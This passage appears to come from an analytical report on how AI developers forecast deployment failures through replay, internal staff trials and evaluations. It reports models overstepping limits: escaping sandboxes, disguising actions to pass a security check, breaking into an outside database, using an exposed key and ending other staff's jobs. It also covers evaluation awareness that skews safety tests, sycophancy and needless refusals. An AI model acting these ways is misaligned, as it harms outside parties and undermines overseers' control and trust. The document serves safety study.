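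OpenAI considers this good news, since engineers can improve a replay environment but can't stop users from changing what they ask. That seems reasonable for ordinary chat. However, the limit of 2.5 comes from a single release, and people's uses of ChatGPT didn't change abruptly when GPT-5.4 arrived. The researchers warn that old conversations may not work as well when a new model comes with major new abilities or tools.

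A developer can also look for this kind of error before release by replaying the currently deployed model on its own conversations. GPT-5.2's live rate of calculator hacking was 11.0 per 100,000. If the replay had produced a rate of only 1 or 2, the team would have known not to trust a low forecast for its successor.

### How much the live rate itself moves

The live rate also changes while the same model is in service, though the comparisons so far have treated it as fixed. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out GPT-5.4 because they had only two weeks of data for it. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Switching models made more difference than week-to-week variation only in the categories with the largest changes.

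Some of this variation is real, because users ask different things during term time and holidays, and OpenAI changes ChatGPT's behaviour by editing its system prompt and other settings while a model is in service. Chance probably accounts for some of it too. The GPT-5 sample averages about 14,000 conversations a week, so a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would turn up once or twice a week. Three cases one week and none the next would look like a large change even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

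The GPT-5.4 live rates cover the second and third weeks after release. Because rates drift, a forecast that matched them could be wrong a month later. An error of 1.5 may also be close to the smallest possible for a single-number forecast of a rate that drifts by a similar amount, though the study doesn't establish what the smallest possible error is.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 replayed conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, the last of them almost five weeks old at release. The researchers chose a long period to cover more kinds of request and to even out seasonal effects. They now think the most recent conversations might have been better. For GPT-5.4, newer conversations would have helped only modestly compared with a more faithful environment, because old conversations caused the smaller share of the largest errors.

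### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI later published forecasts for two more releases. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI calls its replay method "still experimental" and acknowledges "sometimes significant biases". It found these by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic and comparing the result with the live rates.

OpenAI then changed its method too much to check those forecasts fairly. It forecast that GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy about 56 times per 100,000 answers, and eleven weeks later it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second forecast is 85% lower, but in the second card OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models in this category, so nearly all of the drop must come from the new way of measuring. OpenAI merged its hate and harassment categories in another test in the same card, and may have redrawn the policy categories for these forecasts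 too.

The new method reproduces live rates better. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. Most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance could explain them. This result is encouraging after the problems with GPT-5.4, but the test covers only the replay environment.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5, with two statistically significant changes: 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful answers on mental health. OpenAI tested for significance at the 10% level and did not correct for testing several categories. With around ten categories, one significant result would be likely to appear by chance. The predicted rise in sexual content, a factor of 1.4, also falls in the range where the earlier replays got the direction right in only 8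 of 14 cases.

GPT-5.4 was the only release up to July 2026 for which OpenAI had compared blinded ChatGPT forecasts with live rates. OpenAI again reports results on difficult prompts in its document on the August update to GPT-5.6, but the chapter on disallowed content has no section on forecasts.

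## Whether the model can tell a replay from a test

All these forecasts assume that the candidate answers a replayed request as it would a real one. It may not do so if it takes the replay for a test and therefore behaves better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

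The argument for replay is that a model can recognise a test only from clues in what it reads, and a real user's request contains few of them. If the model doesn't suspect a test, it should behave as it does in live use. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test, but this doesn't show whether a model that suspects nothing behaves as it does in live use.

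### Three measures of recognition

The researchers compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with a replay of its own conversations and with six groups of traditional evaluations. They used three measures:

- A separate copy of GPT-5.2, the detector, reads the whole transcript and classifies it as real use or a test.
- A monitor searches the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it is being tested for alignment.
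- Another monitor searches for reasoning about oversight in general, such as how someone will grade the answer. OpenAI calls this "metagaming".

The classification task follows a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Williams and colleagues add the replay to see whether the detector treats it more like real use or more like a test.

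| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
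| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector recognised nearly all the private tests too, so it didn't depend on having seen the questions in training. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real conversations as tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

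The zeros in the third column are unsurprising because the last four tests measure ability, not alignment. The monitors also judged the model's decisions to have been influenced by thoughts about testing or oversight more often in the two groups of alignment tests than in the replay.

The replay scored slightly lower than real use on all three measures. The difference is probably not due to chance, because each group contained more than 200,000 transcripts. For example, statements about alignment tests appeared in about 54 real answers and 21 replayed ones. The replay software may have caused the difference, but nothing here suggests that GPT-5.2 took the replay for a test.

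### What similar detection rates leave open

A replayed request is almost word for word what a real user wrote. If the detector relies mostly on the format of the request, it will give nearly the same result for live and replayed transcripts, even if the replay contains other giveaways, such as an out-of-date web page or a gap where the software removed a name.

A stricter test would tell the detector how replay works, show it a real and a replayed answer to the same request, and ask which is which. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for coding sessions with simulated tools, but its ChatGPT figures come from classifying one transcript at a time. Those figures support the claim that GPT-5.2 didn't label replayed conversations as tests more often than it did real ones. This is narrower than OpenAI's statement to general readers that models "don't seem to be able to distinguish" the two.

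GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the incumbent wrote the earlier answers, and the candidate might notice that it would have worded them differently. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which continued GPT-5.2's conversations, is somewhat reassuring. A grader found that GPT-5.4 wrote about being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replayed answers and 2.2 of every 100,000 live ones, but the replay figure is based on only about five answers.

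The same forecast shows why the second step of the argument needs separate evidence. GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested about as often in replay as in live use, yet the replay badly underestimated its calculator hacking, probably because of the software difference. A developer who had checked only whether the model recognised the replay as a test would have missed that error.

Replay can work even if the model sometimes treats a conversation as a test. If GPT-5.2 is unusually careful with homework questions because they look like exams, it will be equally careful with them in replay and in live use, so the forecast will still be right. The forecast can be wrong if the model detects something that appears only in replay, especially in conversations where it would otherwise fail.

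Suppose a model would fail in 20 of 100,000 live conversations. When those conversations are replayed, it recognises 5% of them as replays and behaves perfectly in those. If recognition is unrelated to failure, the replay will show about 19 failures, which is close enough. But the 5,000 conversations it recognises could include all 20 in which it would have failed, and then the replay would show none. The average detection rate is 5% in both cases, but a developer could check for the second by measuring detection separately on requests like those that made earlier models fail.

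Each new candidate also needs its own measurement, because a later model may detect cues that GPT-5.2 did not. In the simulated coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the simulated version more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Recognition that the model doesn't write down

Two of the three measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, and the third asks a separate copy of the model, so none can show that the model recognised a test while answering but didn't say so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that if models act on such unspoken recognition, monitoring their outputs will systematically miss it.

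Heidari and colleagues looked for test recognition in six open-weight models, whose internal activations researchers can read. They used a probe, a simple calculation that classifies prompts as real use or tests from the model's activations. At the best layer of each model, the probe achieved an AUC above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The probe's reading was nearly unrelated to what the model wrote, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model.

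We would expect this if models often recognise tests without saying so. However, the probe may partly have picked up differences in subject and style, because the real prompts came from WildChat and the test prompts from benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues also shifted the activations of four models in the direction the probe uses to identify tests. The models then wrote about being tested more often or more explicitly, so the probe probably captures something related to recognising tests, though not necessarily a belief that they are being tested.

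Training can make it harder to measure whether a model recognises a test. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare an early version of the o3 model with the released one. On one alignment test, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for the right reasons or has stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.4, which wrote about being tested 2.2 times per 100,000 answers in live use, compared with 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

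Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. Researchers with that access can suppress the activations associated with being tested and see whether the model behaves differently.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

When Anthropic suppressed these activations in Claude Mythos Preview, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and follow harmful system prompts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. The suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the activations suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without intervention. Recognizing tests probably inflated Mythos Preview's safety scores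 for misuse more than for deception.

An earlier case shows how a model's recognition of tests can make the benefit of safety training uncertain. OpenAI reported in 2025 that training against scheming had cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one of the researchers says that some of this training at least doubled the model's evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that better recognition of tests may have confounded the results. Schoen and colleagues' experiments with inserted and deleted thoughts suggest that recognition had some effect, but the drop in covert actions doesn't show how large that effect was.

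Researchers can also compare answers that mention a test with answers that don't. Bharadwaj summarises work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Such a correlation can have another cause, because a crude request for bomb-making instructions both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. Knecht and colleagues avoided that problem by changing the reasoning directly and found small effects at most.

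Recognising a test doesn't always go with better behaviour either. On another of OpenAI's alignment tests, the released version of o3 reasoned about oversight in 54.5% of samples, up from 23.5% for an early version, while misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can recognise a test and still be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards. So a developer can't correct test scores by assuming that recognition improves them by a fixed amount.

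Telling the model that it isn't being tested may be easier, but real system prompts don't usually contain such reassurances, so adding one makes the test less like live use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tried this on a model trained to react to tests by producing a marker in its answers. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. This model was trained to react this way, so others may respond differently.

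### What a model in internal use might recognise

Limited internal use involves real requests, so in one sense the model has no test to recognise. It might still work out from project names, the tools or the code it is asked to change that it is inside the company that built it.

The UK AI Security Institute built an imitation of Claude Code as Anthropic might use it internally, with another model playing the user and supplying the tools' responses (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). To check its realism, the institute gave the imitation ordinary tasks summarised from its own staff's use of Claude Code. It then asked models to compare the simulated sessions with the real ones and pick out the evaluation. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

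The imitation was less convincing when the tasks gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. Every model that Souly and colleagues asked to compare sessions rated the ones with these tasks as more test-like than real use. Across all the research scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Some models also expressed doubt that they were really deployed inside Anthropic.

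A model can therefore recognise a test from its task even when the surroundings look real. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Replay and internal use have an advantage in forecasting ordinary failures because their tasks are real. Researchers who stage rare situations have to make them more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses two techniques to do this. The simulator revises its actions using feedback from a copy of the model under test, and the model is placed in software that resembles a real coding agent's. Together, the techniques improved realism more than either did alone.

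Actual internal use provides some evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations, and that none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. This is reassuring about what the models wrote, but reviewers confirmed only cases that had already been flagged, and the count can't include cases where a model recognized the environment without mentioning it in its reasoning.

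For internal use, it matters more whether the model thinks someone is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model whose good behaviour depends on that belief may misbehave when it thinks nobody is. If staff watch the candidate more closely than anyone will after release, and the model can tell, its record in internal use will look too good. A developer could test for this by replaying internal sessions twice, once unchanged and once with the company's name and other identifying details replaced, and comparing the failure rates.

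## Use by a small group of staff before release

A developer learns little from limited internal use without observing it closely, though close observation may change how the model behaves. Software companies have long had employees try unfinished products, a practice engineers call dogfooding, and they mostly learn what the employees happen to mention. To check a forecast, a developer also needs to know how many tasks the staff gave the model, how many went wrong, and what offline evaluation had predicted.

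### Setting up the trial

The developer first decides who gets access and when. Anthropic describes its procedure in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected outside partners. Staff could previously use a new version as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. Anthropic added a 24-hour check for Mythos Preview because it was so much more capable than earlier models. During the check, only a small testing group had access, and Anthropic kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, where it could act on the company's systems. Specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments, one of which replayed a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation and opened the model to staff.

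The developer also decides which files the model may change, which networks it may reach and which actions a person must approve. Tight permissions limit the damage from a mistake, but they also limit what the trial can reveal. If an agent can't delete anything, staff can't learn whether it would delete the wrong thing. Staff may loosen the permissions as they come to trust the model. Anthropic's employees often gave Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models and checked on it less often, because it was so reliable.

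For every session, the developer should store the request, the model's reasoning, each command and its result, and the versions of the model and software. It can then learn of problems from staff reports and from an automatic monitor that searches the stored sessions. With Mythos Preview, staff and the monitor found different problems. Staff complained about dense, jargon-filled prose, needless refusals and a tendency to continue with a task when the model should have waited for a person. The monitor found rare attempts to get round restrictions and, even more rarely, dishonest behaviour. Staff reports are useful because few developers would think to write a grader for problems like jargon. The monitor can catch what staff miss, since an engineer who leaves an agent running for hours won't read every command.

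It also helps to decide beforehand what will stop the trial. One serious action, such as publishing confidential material, might be enough. For minor faults, a threshold rate makes more sense, such as faults in 5 of every 1,000 sessions. Without such a rule, the decision to pause may fall to people who rely on the tool. A pause need not follow a failure. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal activity on its Astra model over security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Halts New Model Rollout Due to Security Worries* (2026).

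When the internal trial ends, the developer can widen access, keep it limited, or change the model or its safeguards and repeat the trial. Changing the model makes some of the evidence outdated. Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times to address unwanted behaviour, and nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents it recorded involved earlier versions. The final version has a much better record, though presumably from less use, and Anthropic believes the tendencies have not completely disappeared.

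### When answers and actions have consequences

In internal use, unlike in a shadow run or a replay, the conversation continues from what the candidate wrote. The user may also act on the answer, and the model's actions take effect. One Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end a single evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all similar jobs, including those of other staff, despite specific warnings to be careful. A replay could easily have missed this, because the tool simulator might not have included the other jobs.

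Real systems also break in ways that test designers don't plan for and test environments usually don't reproduce. Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug blocked it.

Anthropic's 24-hour check found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and the model was cleared for staff use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons for this. Its automatic tester can't easily imitate very long sessions, the worst behaviour is so rare that finding it takes many sessions, and the one-day limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Restricting access to a few people also reduced the variety of tasks.

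In offline tests of its tendencies alone, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. Those results weren't exactly wrong, but the risk rose because the model could do more, so staff gave it harder tasks with less supervision. A fixed test set can't capture that change in use, because its tasks stay the same however capable the model becomes.

Anthropic's monitor gives upper limits on some rates from internal use. These cover earlier versions of Mythos Preview and, to a lesser extent, the final version.

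| Behaviour | Flagged per 100,000 completions |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get round restrictions | Fewer than 10 |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Fewer than 10 |
| Clearly dishonest actions | Fewer than 0.2 |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Fewer than 0.2 |

The behaviour may seem less rare to someone using the model. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds in one session. At 200 completions per session, 10 attempts per 100,000 completions could mean one attempt in every 50 sessions.

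The reported upper limits are also too loose for comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It describes this rate as comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5, but two rates below 0.01% could differ tenfold, and readers can't tell whether these do.

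### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar surprise with a model it designed to work on a problem for very long periods. In May 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, reports that limited internal use of the model had produced failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and that OpenAI had suspended access.

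In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a public submission on GitHub. This should have been impossible, but the model worked for an hour until it found a weakness in the sandbox, then published its result. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

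In another case, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the check, and said so openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI concludes that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A safeguard that judges actions one at a time will miss this.

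Evaluations built for shorter tasks can miss such failures. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded a model that stayed inside its sandbox. The speedrun was an internal evaluation, but of the model's ability to do research. It revealed the failure because the task was long and gave the model a reason to leave the sandbox, which a test of obedience might not have done.

After suspending access, OpenAI made four changes:

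- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole course of a session, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and that reviewers judged all the missed ones low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards.

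OpenAI doesn't give rates for any of this. "Considerably more" could mean that the monitor caught 9 out of 10 cases and the old safeguards caught 3, or that it caught 50 out of 100 and they caught 30. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of unnecessary interruptions, which matters because a monitor that paused every session would catch everything. OpenAI acknowledges that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing interruptions.

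The replay was also a lenient test, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to failures like these. Good results on it therefore don't show how well the safeguards handle unfamiliar situations. The model didn't always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replay, because its behaviour varies by chance and OpenAI couldn't rebuild every environment exactly.

In one of the "low-severity" failures, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. If reviewers rated this as minor because it did no damage, their rating reflected luck. The attempt should still count in a forecast, since the next one may not time out.

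OpenAI also says it found that improvement on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. That's plausible, and would be among the more useful results in this field if OpenAI published the test scores and incident rates before and after.

The clean record since access resumed covers only what the monitor and the staff can see. thezvi points out that when these models have escaped, it has mostly been to report that they had finished a task, which is how their developers found out. He warns that if a model escaped for some other reason, people might not hear of it.

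### What OpenAI's testers noticed about GPT-4o

Staff can also raise concerns during internal use that the developer then overrules. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, experienced staff talked to the candidate model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI reports that some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

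A few testers had doubts about OpenAI's update, but the results of the offline evaluations and the small user trial were favourable. The trial was an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users who get the new version with those of users who have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It weighed the results against the testers' doubts and released the update because users had responded positively, a decision it now calls wrong.

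An A/B test of this kind is bad at detecting flattery. A flattering answer pleases the reader, at least at first, so a sycophantic model can get better ratings than an honest one. A larger test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the rewards it used in training, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So the same kind of rating probably helped cause the fault and then helped get the update approved.

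The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. OpenAI found in three days of full release a problem that the trial had missed, probably because the company was by then paying attention to what users wrote as well as whether they approved.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good. This is hard to put into practice, because a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. A vague doubt could instead trigger a short investigation. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, worked out what those had in common and written a grader to detect it. It was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had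 not made that work part of its launch process.

### Faults that staff did not see

Three changes made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's staff used it for weeks without noticing what was wrong. All three changes had passed internal checks, each for a different reason. Anthropic admits in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems users described.

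The earliest change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of thinking the model does before it answers. Internal tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter delays on most tasks, which Anthropic considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests seem to have detected the loss in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much customers would mind, which staff who build the product are poorly placed to judge.

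A bug introduced on 26 March made the model lose its earlier reasoning, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding did not catch it. An experiment running only on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the product displayed the model's reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

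The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Offline evaluation eventually detected a decline that weeks of staff use had not. A 3% drop is too small for anyone to notice in their own work, but a test set can measure it.

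Anthropic explained all this on 23 April, nine days after *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints. The company says specific, reproducible examples from users enabled it to find the faults. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version of Claude Code that the public gets. Staff can test the public version only if they use it, a condition that is easy to overlook because employees tend to want the newest features.

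Small-scale exposure also failed to catch the infrastructure bugs of 2025, but for a different reason. Before a wide rollout, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers check some answers by hand, and deploys changes to small groups first. Anthropic reports that the earliest bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server from 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this much worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A trial in early August could have measured the 0.8% at most, because the traffic change that made the bug serious came later.

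The bug also affected users unevenly. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while many had none. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected fewer than 4 requests in a million. A trial group using that service would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Why staff are a biased sample

Even if staff use the right product, they differ from the public in ways that affect the results. They are skilled, so they write clear requests, recognise bad answers and know which settings to change. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking, users could have raised it again, but most kept the default even after the company made the setting more visible. Engineers who know the product well would probably have changed it sooner and so seen less of the problem.

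Staff are also cooperative. They have no reason to seek help with a crime, and they are unlikely to turn to an experimental model at work because they are lonely. Replay found that harassment, sexual content and answers that encourage emotional reliance all occur in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. A month of internal coding sessions might contain none of the requests that lead to these failures, in which case their absence would not show that the model avoids them.

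A few hundred employees also can't represent the variety of the public. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company admits that it hadn't focused enough on how many of them wanted deeply personal advice. Its expert testers assessed the model as specialists in model design, not as people relying on it during a crisis such as a divorce.

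An AI company's staff also give agents unusual tasks, often long technical jobs with broad permissions and access to valuable systems, so failures such as deleting the wrong files may be more common inside the company than outside. Anthropic warns that cover-ups, which its monitor found in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, could be more frequent in other settings, especially where a task makes concealment an obvious option. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that failures will always be more common in public use.

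It can correct for part of the difference by measuring each kind of task separately. Suppose 95% of staff requests concern coding and 5% concern writing, and the model fails 10 times per 100,000 coding answers and 40 times per 100,000 writing answers. The overall rate among staff is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 11.5 per 100,000. If the public's requests are 20% coding, 60% writing and 20% personal advice, the expected public rate is:

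0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × r = 26 + 0.2r

Here r is the failure rate for personal advice, which the trial can't estimate because no staff member asked for any. If r is 200, the public rate is 66, almost six times the rate among staff. The estimate for writing is also weak, because only a twentieth of the staff's requests were for writing.

The calculation also assumes that staff and the public get equally good answers to the same kind of request, which may not be true if staff write better prompts. Replay uses the public's own words, so for ordinary chat it should give a better forecast than a staff trial, despite its other faults.

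A developer can also recruit outsiders. OpenAI plans in some cases to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and Google initially restricted outside access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Volunteers and selected partners are more like ordinary users than employees are, but they are still people who wanted early access. A small outside trial may also miss serious problems. Anthropic shared earlier versions of Mythos Preview with some outside partners, who reported no serious incidents, while the company was finding dozens when its own staff used the model.

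Staff who observe the model may also want to keep it. After OpenAI suspended its long-running model, an employee wrote that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though doing so hurt its own research (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). He meant this as a good sign for safety, and it is one, but it also suggests that staff may hesitate to report minor faults if they could lose the tool as a result. An automatic monitor that checks every session makes the developer less dependent on what staff choose to report.

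### Harm to people outside the company

Staff know they are using an experimental model, but the people whose systems it can reach have not agreed to its use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher writing in Transformer, compares this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers.

The two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 give the objection some support. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's public contest entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The harm was slight, and the contestants arguably benefited, but OpenAI could not take the information back, and the next leak might reveal something worse than a training trick. In the other, far more serious incident, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without their usual safeguards, together with a more capable unreleased model, escaped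 from a test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Both incidents, however, arose during testing rather than during an employee's ordinary work with the model. The contest entry came from an internal evaluation, and the break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. Other cases also came from testing. In one that OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent looking up earnings figures for a California county used somebody's exposed access key without permission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In another, an agent that needed a web source for its answer uploaded the answer to the internet and cited its own upload.

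The July incidents therefore show that neither internal use nor offline evaluation is safe merely because the public has no access, but they don't show that internal use is more dangerous. A developer that skipped internal use to protect outsiders would still have run the offline test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI argues that access should expand gradually because no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Some failures will appear only in use, and it is better for them to appear while few people have the model and the developer can suspend it. Gradual access is clearly better than immediate public release. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared during limited use, and Anthropic changed the model's training before any wider release.

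The argument for starting with a small group is stronger for chatbots than for agents. If a chatbot gives bad advice to 1 user in 1,000, a trial with 200 people will probably harm no one, and the harm grows roughly in line with the number of users. An agent with internet access can affect outside companies even if only one person is using it. Developers therefore have to expand an agent's permissions gradually, as well as its number of users. The agent should first read files, then change copies of them, then work on live internal systems, and reach outside networks last. This slows the trial and delays the discovery of faults that appear only with wide permissions, but the delay is a burden only on the developer, while a break-in would harm outsiders.

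thezvi raises a further objection, about what developers do with the failures they find. He praises OpenAI for suspending the model and publishing its account, but distinguishes between using a trial to find the underlying problem and using it to patch one symptom after another. If a model will break rules whenever that helps it to finish a task, closing each gap it finds teaches the developer little about the next one, and a more capable model will find more gaps. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions may go deeper than a patch, since a model that has forgotten a rule can't follow it. However, forgetting doesn't explain the disguised attempt to get past the security check, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to avoid the check.

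Both companies later tightened control of internal use. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking the computing jobs its models run inside the company and stopping them quickly. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The longer wait should ease the pressure to look only for blatant failures, which was one weakness of the 24-hour check, but it won't by itself supply the long and varied tasks that the earlier check lacked.

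Some models may never be released. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, and an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff would be the real users of such a model, so their unusual tasks would no longer distort the forecast of live behaviour, but the risk to outsiders would remain for as long as the company ran the model.

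## How rare a failure each method can detect

A staff trial with no serious failures is more reassuring when the trial is larger. Suppose a developer's staff use a candidate model for 50,000 sessions and never see it leak a confidential file. The model may never do this, or it may do it too rarely to show up in 50,000 sessions. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures.

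### The rule of three

If the model fails in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent of one another, the chance of getting through N sessions without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

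p ≈ 3 / N

For the staff trial, the bound is 3 / 50,000, or 6 per 100,000. At that rate, 10 million public conversations a day would include 600 leaks.

| Sample without a failure | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 | Failures a day at that rate, in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6 | 600 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 1 million | 0.3 | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.01 | 1 |

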